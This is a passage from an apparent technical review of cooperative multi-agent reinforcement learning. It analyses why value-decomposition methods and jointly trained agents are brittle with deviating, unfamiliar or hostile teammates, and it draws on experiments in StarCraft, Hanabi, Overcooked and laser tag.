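| **Agent 1 works alone, agent 2 does not join** | 0.25% | 4 | −14.05 | −9.3 |

VDN estimates the value of the best joint action almost exactly, but it gives its lowest value to the correct response to a partner that doesn't join. Because VDN adds up per-agent values, agent 1's advantage for joining must be the same whatever agent 2 does. The true advantage is 6 when agent 2 joins and −14 when it doesn't, and VDN learns the weighted average, $0.95\times6+0.05\times(-14)=5$.

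Least squares then puts most of the error on the rarest combination. If the agents join with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the error in the last row is $20\,p_1p_2$. It is 5 when both act at random, 18.05 here, and approaches 20 as the agents become perfectly reliable. So the fitted value of the right response to a deviating partner becomes less accurate as the team improves at its task.

This wrong team value doesn't directly cause a wrong action. Agent 1 can't see what agent 2 is doing in the same step, and it acts on its own values of 9 and 4 (minus the baseline). Given a partner that joins 95% of the time, joining is the right choice. The average for joining falls below 4 only when agent 2 joins less than 70% of the time, which is the same threshold a fully rational agent would use. Agent 1 is brittle because its values still reflect the 95% from training when it gets a different partner.

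Over several rounds, agent 1 could do better because its history shows when agent 2 failed to join. But its value estimates after a failure are still averages over what agent 2 did next in the training data. If agent 2's failures were independent exploratory actions, it also joined in 95% of the rounds after a failure, so agent 1's averages are still 9 and 4, and it joins again. The same is true after five failures in a row, if the data contain such a run. Training data that include these failures are therefore not enough if the partner still usually joins in the next round.

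The target $y$ contains the same assumption. Standard Q-learning values the next state by its best *joint* action, so it assumes that every agent, including the one that has just failed, will act optimally from the next step on. This assumption, like the one behind Selten's trembles, fails when a teammate has become permanently random.

Persistent failure in a small share of training episodes would be enough to change agent 1's response. Suppose that agent 2 never joins in 2% of training episodes and joins 95% of the time in the rest. After one failure, the chance that agent 2 will never join in that episode is $0.02/(0.02+0.98\times0.05)$, or about 29%. The chance that it joins in the next round is then only about 67%, below the 70% threshold. If agent 1 learns these averages correctly and considers only the next round, it will start by joining and work alone after a single failure.

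### Why QMIX can't rank actions by partner

QMIX allows far more than a sum, but in one respect it has the same limitation. If $Q_1(\text{join})$ is higher than $Q_1(\text{alone})$, then

$$f_s\big(Q_1(\text{join}),Q_2(a_2)\big)\ \ge\ f_s\big(Q_1(\text{alone}),Q_2(a_2)\big)\quad\text{for every } a_2,$$

because $f_s$ never falls when $Q_1$ rises. Joining must therefore rank at least as high as working alone even when agent 2 stays out. The mixing weights can change with the state, but the state doesn't include the action that agent 2 is about to take.

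The last column of the table shows the best fit a QMIX network of unlimited size could achieve on the same data. The fit matches both returns exactly when agent 2 joins. When agent 2 stays out, working alone returns 4, which is 14 points better than the alternative's −10, but the closest fit QMIX can achieve values both choices equally at −9.3, the weighted average of the two returns.

The limitation applies only within a single step. Once a teammate's deviation shows up in an agent's history, the agent's Q-function receives different inputs and can rank its actions differently. Monotonic mixing therefore can't explain why a team keeps playing badly for a whole battle after one unit has visibly stopped helping.

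### What richer decompositions change

Several methods drop or loosen these restrictions. QTRAN trains a separate joint Q-function with no restriction on its form and ties the agents' values to it loosely. Leaving aside a correction for partial observability, the condition is

$$\sum_i Q_i(a_i)-Q_{joint}(a)\ \begin{cases}=0 & \text{if } a \text{ is the best joint action,}\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

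In QTRAN, the sum of the agents' individual values must be accurate at the best joint action but may be far too high everywhere else. Son and colleagues tested QTRAN in a game where two agents each choose A, B or C. The reward is 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. VDN and QMIX learned policies that earn 0, while QTRAN learned the one that earns 8. But when one agent chose A and the other chose B, QTRAN's individual values summed to 6.13, although the true reward was −12. QTRAN's joint network had the correct value, but the agents don't use that network when they act.

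QPLEX covers every team value that IGM allows. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, split each agent's Q-function into the value of its best action, $V_i$, and an advantage $A_i(a_i)=Q_i(a_i)-V_i$, which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The team value is then

$$Q_{tot}(a)=\sum_i V_i+\sum_i\lambda_i(a)\,A_i(a_i),\qquad \lambda_i(a)>0,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ may depend on the whole joint action. (The full network also adjusts $V_i$ and $A_i$ with central information.)

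This is enough to fit the joining game exactly. Let the $V_i$ sum to 10, and let the advantage be −1 both for agent 1 working alone and for agent 2 staying out. When only agent 1 works alone, a weight of 6 on its advantage gives the correct team value of 4. When only agent 2 stays out, a weight of 20 on its advantage gives −10. When both deviate, a weight of 3 on each advantage gives 4. If agent 2 stays out, the team value is now correctly higher when agent 1 works alone than when it joins. But agent 1's own value for joining is still higher by 1, and at execution QPLEX removes the part that combines the agents' values, so agent 1 joins just as it would under VDN.

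In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) kept the monotonic mixing but weighted errors on some joint actions more heavily than others. One version gives full weight to the best joint action and a smaller weight $\alpha$ to all others. Another gives full weight to any joint action whose value the current fit underestimates. A second, unrestricted network supplies the targets. They argue that if only the greedy policy matters, the value of the best joint action matters more than the values of worse ones. They acknowledge that the monotonic function will probably be less accurate for joint actions with a low weight. Most joint actions in which one agent deviates from a good plan have a low weight.

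All three methods find the best joint action more reliably, but none lets an agent adapt to something it can't observe. A complete IGM class can even make an agent less cautious than VDN does. If agent 2 joined only 10% of the time in the data, VDN would value joining at its average return of −8, and agent 1 would work alone. QPLEX can fit all four returns exactly, however often each occurs, so agent 1 would join because the return is still highest when both agents join. An agent trained with VDN acts as if its partner will do what it did in training, while an agent trained with a perfect fit from the full IGM class acts as if its partner will do its part of the best joint action.

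Wang and colleagues present this independence from the data as an advantage, which it is for learning the task. They prove that an idealized learner with the full IGM class converges to the optimal values from any data in which every joint action can occur. VDN-style fitting has no such guarantee. In a two-state game, VDN's values grew without limit on uniformly random data but stayed stable when only 10% or 1% of actions were exploratory. VDN is therefore most stable when the data stay close to what the team already does and so contain the fewest deviations.

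Training against deviating partners therefore has to treat the deviation as part of the environment, outside the team's control. Adding a partner's bad actions to the data as if the partner had chosen them as a member of the team isn't enough, because the learner maximizes over the partner's action as well and computes values as if the partner will choose a better one next time.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that overrides one random unit's action for one step and then, for three steps, overrides the actions of the units whose values change most in response. Across six StarCraft maps, ordinary QMIX won 98.7% of battles without interference, 78.6% when random units took random actions at random moments, and 39.4% under the attack. A QMIX team trained against the attack won 93.4% under it and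 99.4% without it.

If the attack was about equally severe for both teams, about 54 of the 59 points that ordinary QMIX lost were avoidable. The robust team used the same monotonic mixing, so the restriction on the team value can't explain most of the loss. Lee and colleagues report similar trends with VDN and QPLEX, which suggests that the complete IGM class gives little protection by itself. These disturbances were short, though, and a permanently broken unit may require a different response.

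### Relative overgeneralization and the safety it may provide

Averaging over partners can also stop a team from learning to cooperate. If agent 2 joins only half of the time because it is still exploring, joining earns agent 1 an average of 0, while working alone earns 4. Agent 1 learns to work alone, and agent 2 then has no reason to join. In this failure, known as *relative overgeneralization*, learners settle on an action that does well with many partner actions, because their partners' exploration lowers the average reward of the action that would be best with full cooperation.

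Son and colleagues trained predators in a hunting task that gave a reward of 1 if at least two of them caught the prey together and a penalty if one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, predators trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

One remedy is to give less weight to bad outcomes that may be a partner's fault. Rashid and colleagues describe several such methods for independent learners. Lauer and Riedmiller's method ignores every update that would lower a value, and hysteretic Q-learning makes such updates at a smaller learning rate. In the joining game, the first method would value joining at 10 if agent 2 had ever joined. With the second, if the learning rate for downward updates is a fifth of the rate for upward ones, agent 1 keeps joining until agent 2 joins less than about 32% of the time, instead of 70%. Both methods counter the retreat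 by making the agent less sensitive to its partner's unreliability.

Hou, Dou and colleagues, in *Gradient-Protected Value Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, do something similar for value decomposition. With a squared error, the training signal for $Q_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Q_i}\,\tfrac12\big(Q_{tot}-y\big)^2=\big(Q_{tot}-y\big)\,\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}.$$

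Since the last factor is never negative, a sample raises $Q_i$ when the team value is too low and lowers it when the team value is too high. A successful attempt to join together may therefore raise agent 1's value for joining, while a failed attempt lowers the same value. Hou and colleagues call this *gradient interference*. It is the averaging in Theorem 1 at the level of individual samples.

The method groups similar states and identifies the most promising joint action in each group. It then gives less weight to samples that share some agent's action with that joint action but push in the opposite direction. In a hunting task where eight predators were penalized for attacking alone, QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN all failed to learn to hunt together, while the new method and weighted QMIX succeeded. QPLEX can represent the right values, so its failure was not due to a limited function class. On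 a StarCraft map with eight units against nine, the win rate rose from 83% with no down-weighting to 92% when the conflicting samples had a tenth of their normal weight.

One of their examples of interference is a teammate that recklessly rushes at the enemy while the others coordinate their fire. The method deliberately reduces the influence of such samples because they are noise for learning the joint tactic, but an agent needs them to learn what to do about a reckless teammate.

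This suggests that removing relative overgeneralization also removes a safety margin. None of these papers tests that with a deviating teammate, but we can check it by hand in two games from the other AAAI paper, *Beyond Monotonicity*. In it, Hu, Cui and colleagues removed QMIX's requirement that the mixing weights be non-negative. They argue that with nearly greedy exploration, training escapes from any perfect fit that violates IGM, because such fits are unstable saddle points. The proof can't be right as stated, because their loss is a weighted sum of squares, so a fit with zero loss is a minimum and not a saddle point. The experiments don't depend on the proof, and in both games the unrestricted version found the best joint action while QMIX missed it.

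In their Game B, the payoffs are:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent plays C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

QMIX learned that both agents should play C, for a return of 10. The unrestricted version learned that both should play A, for a return of 12. If the partner switches to B, the QMIX agent still gets 10, but the unrestricted agent gets 0. It could have earned 10 by playing C, so 10 of the 12 points it loses are avoidable. In this game, the unrestricted version gives up a guaranteed 10 points to gain 2 in training.

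In Game A, the team receives 12 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX learns to play B or C, which is no safer than playing A. All three actions have a worst case of −12, which B and C reach when the partner plays A. With a partner that picks uniformly at random, all three average −4. Avoiding A therefore gives up the reward of 12 available with a good partner and gains nothing on average with a random one.

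The inference therefore holds when the learners retreat to an action that gives about the same reward whatever the partner does, as in Game B and the joining game. The fleeing predators are probably similar, since an agent that stays away from the prey can't catch it alone. But the teams whose brittleness most needs explaining, such as StarCraft teams that win nearly every battle, have evidently learned to rely on each other, so they no longer have whatever margin a retreat would have given them.

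Hu and colleagues' version also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on hard StarCraft maps and in simulated football. For those tests, they added a reward for visiting novel states. They also computed the target from the next joint action actually taken instead of the best one, which is hard to find without IGM. The gain may therefore not come from the mixing alone. Using the action taken also means that the value of a state includes partners' later mistakes, which removes some of standard Q-learning's optimism about the next step.

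### What centralized critics have in common with this

MADDPG and MAPPO don't break a team value into parts, so the restrictions of VDN and QMIX don't apply to them. MADDPG's critic can represent all four returns of the joining game, but the actor learns from the critic's estimates averaged over the teammates' actions in the replay buffer. The critic may correctly estimate that working alone returns 4 when agent 2 stays out, but this has little effect on the actor if agent 2 rarely stayed out.

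MAPPO increases the probability of actions that turn out better than the value function predicted. If each agent joins 95% of the time, the prediction is 8.75. Joining then earns $9-8.75=0.25$ more than predicted on average, and working alone earns 4.75 less. The difference is 5, the same advantage that VDN gave to joining. Wang and colleagues point out a similar relationship between VDN and COMA, an actor-critic method that compares each action with what the agent would have earned on average by following its usual policy. VDN and COMA differ mainly in the baseline. If every joint action pays the same, VDN credits each of the $n$ agents with $1/n$ of the reward, and COMA credits them with nothing.

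Independent Q-learning learns the same ranking without any central information. Agent 1 would record the average reward of each of its actions, 9 for joining and 4 for working alone, and would keep joining with a new partner for the same reason as the VDN agent.

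## Experiments that pair agents with partners from other training runs

An agent whose value estimates reflect its teammates' behavior in training should do worse with a teammate that is just as skilled but behaves differently. The simplest test is to train several teams separately on the same task, then swap members between them. Often the training runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial network weights and the random choices during training. *Self-play* tests an agent with its own training partner, and *cross-play* tests it with a partner from another run.

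### How a convention forms

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever at the same moment. They get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are interchangeable, so there are ten equally good conventions, and each works only if both players follow it.

Suppose two agents learn this game together and at first pull every lever about equally often. The average reward agent 2 gets from a lever equals the probability that agent 1 pulls it. By chance, agent 1 starts out pulling lever 3 in 12% of rounds and each of the others in about 9.8%. Lever 3 is therefore slightly better for agent 2, which begins to favor it. That makes lever 3 more attractive to agent 1 as well, and the preference grows until both agents nearly always pull it. Neither can then increase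 its reward by switching alone. If agent 1 pulls lever 3 in 95% of rounds, any other lever gets agent 2 at most 0.05 on average, so trying other levers reinforces agent 2's preference for lever 3.

Another run may settle on lever 7 by chance. Both teams then score 1 in self-play, but a pair with one agent from each scores 0. The whole loss counts as avoidable, even though an agent playing a single round can't know which lever a stranger will pull.

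In a longer task, an agent can find out which convention its partner follows, but how easily depends on what the convention is about. Some conventions are choices within the task, such as which of several dishes two cooks prepare. A new partner can see the choice in what the other cook picks up, and needs only ordinary cooking skills to follow it. Other conventions are arbitrary signals, which are common in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which tells a partner which of its cards have a certain color or rank. Agents that train together often give these hints a second meaning. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found one agent that used color hints to indicate that its teammate could probably discard its fourth card, and another that used the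 different colors to indicate which card to play. The rules of the game don't help a new partner work out either meaning.

### The cross-play matrix

Researchers usually collect the results of a partner swap in a matrix. For a two-player game, let run $i$ produce the team $(\pi_i,\mu_i)$. Row $i$, column $j$ of the matrix holds $J(\pi_i,\mu_j)$, the return when the first player from run $i$ plays with the second player from run $j$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the average self-play and cross-play scores of $S$ runs in essentially this form:

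$$\overline{SP}=\frac1S\sum_i J(\pi_i,\mu_i),\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}J(\pi_i,\mu_j).$$

For three lever teams, two of which happened to settle on lever 3, the matrix is:

| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent from run 1 (lever 3)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent from run 2 (lever 7)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent from run 3 (lever 3)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

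The self-play average is 1 and the cross-play average is 1/3. Runs 1 and 3 share a convention and work perfectly with each other. In the matrix, runs that share a convention form a group with high scores among themselves.

The matrix also gives a lower bound on the avoidable loss without training a best response. The best response to $\mu_j$ earns at least as much as $\pi_j$, the partner that $\mu_j$ trained with. So when $\pi_i$ plays with $\mu_j$, the avoidable loss is at least $J(\pi_j,\mu_j)-J(\pi_i,\mu_j)$. Averaged over all mixed pairs, this bound is exactly $\overline{SP}-\overline{XP}$. The entire gap between self-play and cross-play is therefore avoidable in the sense of the formula. As with the levers, though, some of it may come from not knowing the partner. Swapping in a random or hostile teammate gives no such bound, because nobody has shown that any policy can do well with that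 teammate.

One bad run affects a whole row and column of the matrix, so the cells aren't independent measurements. Wolski and colleagues found that three of the eight seeds of one program were noticeably weaker than the rest. To get valid confidence intervals, they used each seed in only one pairing per program.

### Laser tag

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used such matrices to measure how much agents overfit to their training partners, an effect they named *joint policy correlation*. Their agents were independent learners, each with its own network. The measure is the fraction of the average self-play return that is lost in cross-play, $(\overline{SP}-\overline{XP})/\overline{SP}$.

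The agents moved around small grid worlds and saw only part of them. In laser tag, an agent earned a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam, which sent the victim back to a starting position. In Gathering, the agents collected apples, and in Pathfind, each earned a point once both had reached their destinations. The returns below are the sum of both agents' points.

| Task | Own partner | Partner from another run | Loss |
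|---|---|---|---|
| **Laser tag, first map** | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| **Laser tag, second map** | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% |
| **Laser tag, third map** | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| **Gathering** | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| **Pathfind** | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2.2% |

(For the second map, Lanctot and colleagues give a loss of 62.5%, but their two returns work out to 61%.)

The loss in laser tag was greater on larger maps, where more was hidden from the agents. There was almost no loss in the other two tasks, which Lanctot and colleagues suggest is because those tasks hardly require coordination. Agents trained with the same method can therefore be very sensitive to a partner swap or barely affected by it, depending on the task.

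Laser tag isn't a good model of a cooperative team, since each agent scores by tagging the other. The agents affect each other's scores somewhat, but a lower total could just mean that agents from different training runs meet less often. Hanabi has a shared score and doesn't have this problem.

### Hanabi

Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player Hanabi teams separately with an actor-critic method and tested the ten best in all combinations, along with one agent trained with Rainbow, a method based on Q-learning. Each combination played 1,000 games. The teams scored 20 or more out of 25 points with their own partners and far less with the others, and some agents scored essentially zero with every unfamiliar partner. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) gives ranges of 20 to 22 points with their own partners and 0 to 5 with others. The scoring rule makes the drop steeper,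 because a team that loses all its lives gets zero however many cards it has played, and misreading a hint can easily make it lose a life. In four-player games, one agent playing with three copies of another also did much worse than in self-play.

Separate runs can also learn nearly identical strategies, as the Rainbow runs in the same study did. These agents rarely hinted at colors and mostly used rank hints to show that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect two reasons for the similarity. Rainbow agents remembered only the last action, which ruled out most complicated codes. They also explored so heavily at the start that nearly every game failed, so all runs may have begun learning from values close to zero. In terms of the lever game, the runs would have had fewer levers to choose from and been less likely to favor one by chance. The similarity came with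 a somewhat lower self-play score, 20.6 points for the best Rainbow agent against 22.7 for the best actor-critic agent, though the latter also trained for 200 times as many steps.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues tried to prevent arbitrary conventions directly. Their method, Other-Play, relies on symmetries of the task, which are relabelings that change nothing of importance. In Hanabi, swapping the names of the colors leaves the game the same. So in each training episode, every agent sees the colors under its own random relabeling. An agent can no longer teach its partner that a blue hint means "play your first card", because the partner sees a different color each time. The objective becomes

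$$\max_{\pi,\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\mu))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a randomly chosen symmetry and $\phi(\mu)$ is the partner's policy after the relabeling.

In a version of the lever game in which one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, agents trained with ordinary self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, so two separately trained agents choose the same lever with probability 1/9. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the others. They score 0.1 less in self-play, but average 0.9 instead of about 0.11 when paired with separately trained Other-Play agents.

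The Hanabi experiments built on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game. Some versions added an auxiliary task of predicting whether each card is playable, discardable or unknown. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 models of each version, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
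| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **SAD with auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost the same, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed a difference of nearly 20 points in cross-play. Being so incompatible neither raised nor lowered the plain SAD agents' self-play scores by much. By the bound above, at least 21 of their 24 points were avoidable losses. In one mixed pair, an agent hinted at the fifth color to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

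Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on telling the colors apart. Agents can still agree that *any* color hint means a particular move, and the worst partner among the Other-Play agents used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card". In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), Other-Play agents trained for three to five players again scored well in self-play but poorly in cross-play.

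Swapping seeds is a fairly mild test, since real partners would at least come from different programmers. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They wrote 22 variants of the algorithm, with different network designs, learning-rate schedules and other details, and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. Partners from the same variant scored 4.89 on average, and partners from different variants scored 4.85. For this algorithm, swapping seeds was therefore a good substitute for using independent programmers. It may be a much worse substitute for using partners trained with a different algorithm, since Nekoei and colleagues found large losses in those pairings.

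### People as partners

People are a harder test, because no training run produced their conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. (Here a team kept its points when this happened, so the scores aren't comparable to those of Bard and colleagues.)

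The self-play agent was a strong baseline, scoring 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. It lost little when paired with these agents but still did badly with people, so a high cross-play score is weak evidence that an agent's habits make sense to people or to agents trained by other methods.

A more direct approach is to train an agent with a model of the people it will meet, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2019 with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe the approach as building a model of a human partner from human behavior, then training an approximate best response to that model. If the model is accurate, we can estimate a self-play agent's avoidable loss by subtracting its score with people from the best-response agent's score with people. A cross-play matrix can't provide this estimate because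 it doesn't include human partners.

### Cooks who agree on the recipe and still fail

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Overcooked with both task conventions and room for arbitrary signals. Two cooks stand on opposite sides of a divided kitchen and have 40 steps to deliver one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so neither cook can make one alone, and they can't talk about which one to make. Each cook must chop an ingredient and put it on a shared plate, and the cook on the right then delivers the dish.

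Biswas and colleagues trained nine teams with independent PPO, each with a different seed. The agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their own partners and in 18.75% with unseen ones. Every unseen partner had always succeeded with its own team, so the full drop of 81.25 points was avoidable as the formula defines it.

Different recipes explain part of the drop. However, agents that had settled on the same recipe also often failed together. A count confirms that the recipe can't be the whole explanation. If nine runs are spread as evenly as possible over three recipes, 18 of the 72 mixed pairings still share a recipe, and any other spread gives more. If a shared recipe were enough for success, the cross-play average would have to be at least 25%. (This assumes that the 18.75% is the average over these 72 pairings.)

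Biswas and colleagues conclude that the agents had also developed signals with no connection to the task. That would explain the result, but so would the simpler possibility that an unfamiliar partner, by chopping a few steps later or waiting at a different counter, puts the agent into a state it never met in training. With only 40 steps, even a short hesitation can make the episode fail. The success rates alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

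Their remedy, NestRL, interrupts the mutual reinforcement that creates conventions. In ordinary joint training, both agents change at once, so a chance preference in one can spread to the other and back. NestRL trains each agent against partners whose policies are frozen, in three steps:

1. The level-0 agents are hand-written programs, each of which always makes the same salad.
2. A level-1 agent trains with all the level-0 agents. Since it doesn't know which salad its partner will make, it learns to wait and see, and it committed to a recipe after its partner in 85.5% of episodes.
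3. A level-2 agent trains with ten level-1 agents. Because these wait, it learns to take the lead, and it committed first in 79.6% of episodes.

The learner can adjust to its partner at each level, but the partner's weights are frozen, so the two can't invent a private code together. Biswas and colleagues also prove that no signaling convention emerges in this kind of training, assuming a single policy can do perfectly with every frozen partner at each level. The result follows almost directly from their definition of a signaling convention as a solution that is incompatible with every other solution. A policy that is optimal with several partners outside the convention can't be part of it. The proof doesn't guarantee success with unfamiliar partners. It also covers level-1 agents, yet Biswas and colleagues were able to choose training and test groups whose level-1 agents rarely succeeded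 with each other, probably because both agents waited.

The six agent designs trained this way lost between 4.9 and 27.7 points when they moved from training partners to unseen ones, compared with 81.25 for the jointly trained agents. The comparison favors the nested agents, because their unseen partners were new level-1 agents, which had learned to follow, while the jointly trained agents faced partners as inflexible as themselves. The language model GPT-6.1, which had no training with any of these partners, succeeded in 89% of episodes with the same level-1 agents, compared with 82% for NestRL's own design. Such partners are evidently easy to work with for any agent that takes the lead. How the nested agents would perform with the jointly trained ones is still unknown.

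A cleaner comparison keeps the unseen partners the same and changes only the training partners. The six designs succeeded in 35% to 63% of episodes with the unseen level-1 agents after training with the hand-written programs alone, and in 68% to 92% after nested training. One design rose from 35% to 92%. The training partners clearly had a large effect here, even though neither group of agents had learned alongside a changing partner.

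In a harder version with six recipes, each partner could make only two of them. NestRL's agent succeeded in 77% of episodes and GPT-6.1 in 33%. GPT-6.1's success rate rose from 16% in the first of five episodes with a partner to 46% in the last, so it learned what its partner could do, but slowly. This test shows how well a general model works with unfamiliar partners, but it provides no evidence on whether language models that train jointly would develop private conventions, since GPT-6.1 had not trained with a partner in this game.

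Finally, 25 people played two rounds of five episodes with each of two agents. They delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the NestRL agent and in 52.0% with an agent trained by PACE, the strongest existing method in the comparison ($p=0.024$). The success rate rose during a round with the NestRL agent and stayed flat with the PACE agent. Participants rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive, at 4.4 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale. The PACE agent had trained with the fixed hand-written programs, so the study supports training with partners that adapt. The study didn't include a jointly trained agent, so it doesn't measure how much worse one would have done with people.

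### The price of finding out

An agent that doesn't know its partner's convention has to spend time discovering it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) measured this time in *ConventionPlay*, using tasks where some conventions give higher returns than others. Their agents train with some partners that always follow a single convention and others that can adapt to several conventions but not all of them. To get the highest return, an agent has to test whether it can lead its partner to a better convention, and adopt the partner's convention if it can't.

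ConventionPlay identifies conventions by grouping policies that score similarly with the same partners in a cross-play matrix. In a twenty-round game, the researchers paired trained agents with a partner that always followed the worst convention. Agents from most other methods adopted that convention within one to three rounds. The ConventionPlay agents tried better conventions for three to six rounds before adopting the partner's.

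Sriraman and colleagues report that this probing lowers performance by 0% to 5% with inflexible partners and raises it by 10% to 50% with adaptive partners. The loss is sometimes somewhat larger. In Task-Relay, a simulated assembly task, with partly unequal payoffs, the better of two ConventionPlay versions scored 74.3 on a normalized scale with inflexible partners, compared with 81.3 for the best other method. With adaptive partners, the corresponding scores were 75.1 and 53.8.

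Even the higher figure is small next to the losses of jointly trained agents in Hanabi and Overcooked. It roughly indicates how much of an avoidable loss comes from not knowing the partner when the task leaves time to learn how the partner behaves. However, the agents in these tests had trained for this kind of uncertainty and only had to identify one of a handful of conventions. Working out what an unfamiliar set of Hanabi hints means would take much longer. Hu, Lerer and colleagues tried related hierarchies of agents in Hanabi and training with a population of partners, but neither produced high cross-play scores.

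Agents can also fail to cooperate when both partners are flexible. In Task-Relay with equal payoffs, one method that trains agents in levels scored 87.1 with inflexible partners but only 5.9 with adaptive ones, because both agents kept waiting for the other to commit. The adaptive partners could do everything the inflexible ones could and more, but the agents had learned to rely on a partner that goes first. Researchers have also proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

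### Whether central information is the cause

Agents can become this dependent on their partners without central information in training. The laser tag agents and the cooks all learned independently. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* reports the same pattern of high self-play and poor cross-play scores for independent Q-learning in Hanabi. Like VDN or MAPPO teams, all these agents learned alongside the same partners from start to finish. Hu, Lerer and colleagues use "centralized training with decentralized execution" as another name for testing agents with the partners they trained with. By that definition, the independent learners belong in the same category as VDN and MAPPO teams, regardless of what information is shared in training.

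This contradicts the hint from LeRoy and Kolb that independent learners might be less brittle. Their IPPO agents lost nothing when a partner changed, while the IPPO cooks lost 81 points. The training method was the same, so the tasks probably explain the difference. The cooking task has three recipes that exclude each other, so separate runs can learn different ones, unlike in a task with one obvious solution. The near-zero losses in Gathering and Pathfind fit this explanation.

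Central information could still make agents more brittle. Jointly trained MAPPO agents form conventions too. In an earlier workshop paper, Sriraman and colleagues trained MAPPO with several seeds and found that the agents fell into groups whose members worked well together but badly with agents from other groups. This shows only that both independent and centralized training have the problem. To find out whether one has it more, researchers would have to train independent and centralized teams on the same task, with the same networks and similar self-play scores, and then swap partners in the same way for both.

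None of these experiments does that. *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021) would be a natural starting point, because it assembled more than 100 self-play Hanabi agents, including some trained with independent Q-learning and some with VDN. But its own experiments test how well an agent copes when it trains with one partner after another. Even a full cross-play matrix of such a pool would need careful interpretation, because the agents also differ in other ways, such as whether they had an auxiliary task. In experiments by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, that task alone raised the cross-play score from 2.5 to 17.7 points.

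Exploration is another such difference. Policy-gradient methods usually add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, weighted by a coefficient $\tau$. In the lever game, an agent does best by choosing each lever $k$ with a probability proportional to $e^{q_k/\tau}$, where $q_k$ is the probability that its partner pulls that lever. If the partner favors one lever by a small amount $x$ over the even 10%, the agent's best reply favors it by about $x/(10\tau)$. The preference therefore doubles at each step when $\tau=0.05$, and a convention forms, but it halves and dies out when $\tau=0.2$.

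Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, prove a general version of this for policies stored as tables. With a high enough entropy coefficient, idealized policy-gradient training reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, so cross-play returns equal self-play returns. Compatible policies can still perform poorly, since two agents that choose among ten levers at random match only a tenth of the time. In Hanabi, though, independent PPO with a high coefficient set a new record for cross-play between seeds, after the researchers made the trained policies pick their most likely actions. The coefficient also greatly affected cross-play in Overcooked and Yokai. This one setting can therefore determine whether independent learners develop private conventions, and researchers who compare independent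 and centralized methods at different coefficients could easily mistake the coefficient's effect for that of central information.

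## Experiments that replace one teammate with a random or hostile one

Most experiments with a random or hostile teammate measure how far the score falls, but not how well the remaining agents could have done. So, unlike a cross-play matrix, they don't show on their own how much of the loss was avoidable.

### One bad unit out of five

Lin and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first such test. Their QMIX team played against a computer-controlled team on the StarCraft map 2s3z. Each team had two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. The researchers took control of one of the QMIX team's Stalkers, left the other four policies unchanged, and played 500 games for each way of choosing that Stalker's actions.

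| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Its trained policy** | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| **At random** | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| **Lowest team value in the mixing network** | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| **Lowest value in its own Q-function** | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| **A policy trained to minimize the team's reward** | 9.39 | 0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the baseline win rate as 98.9%.)

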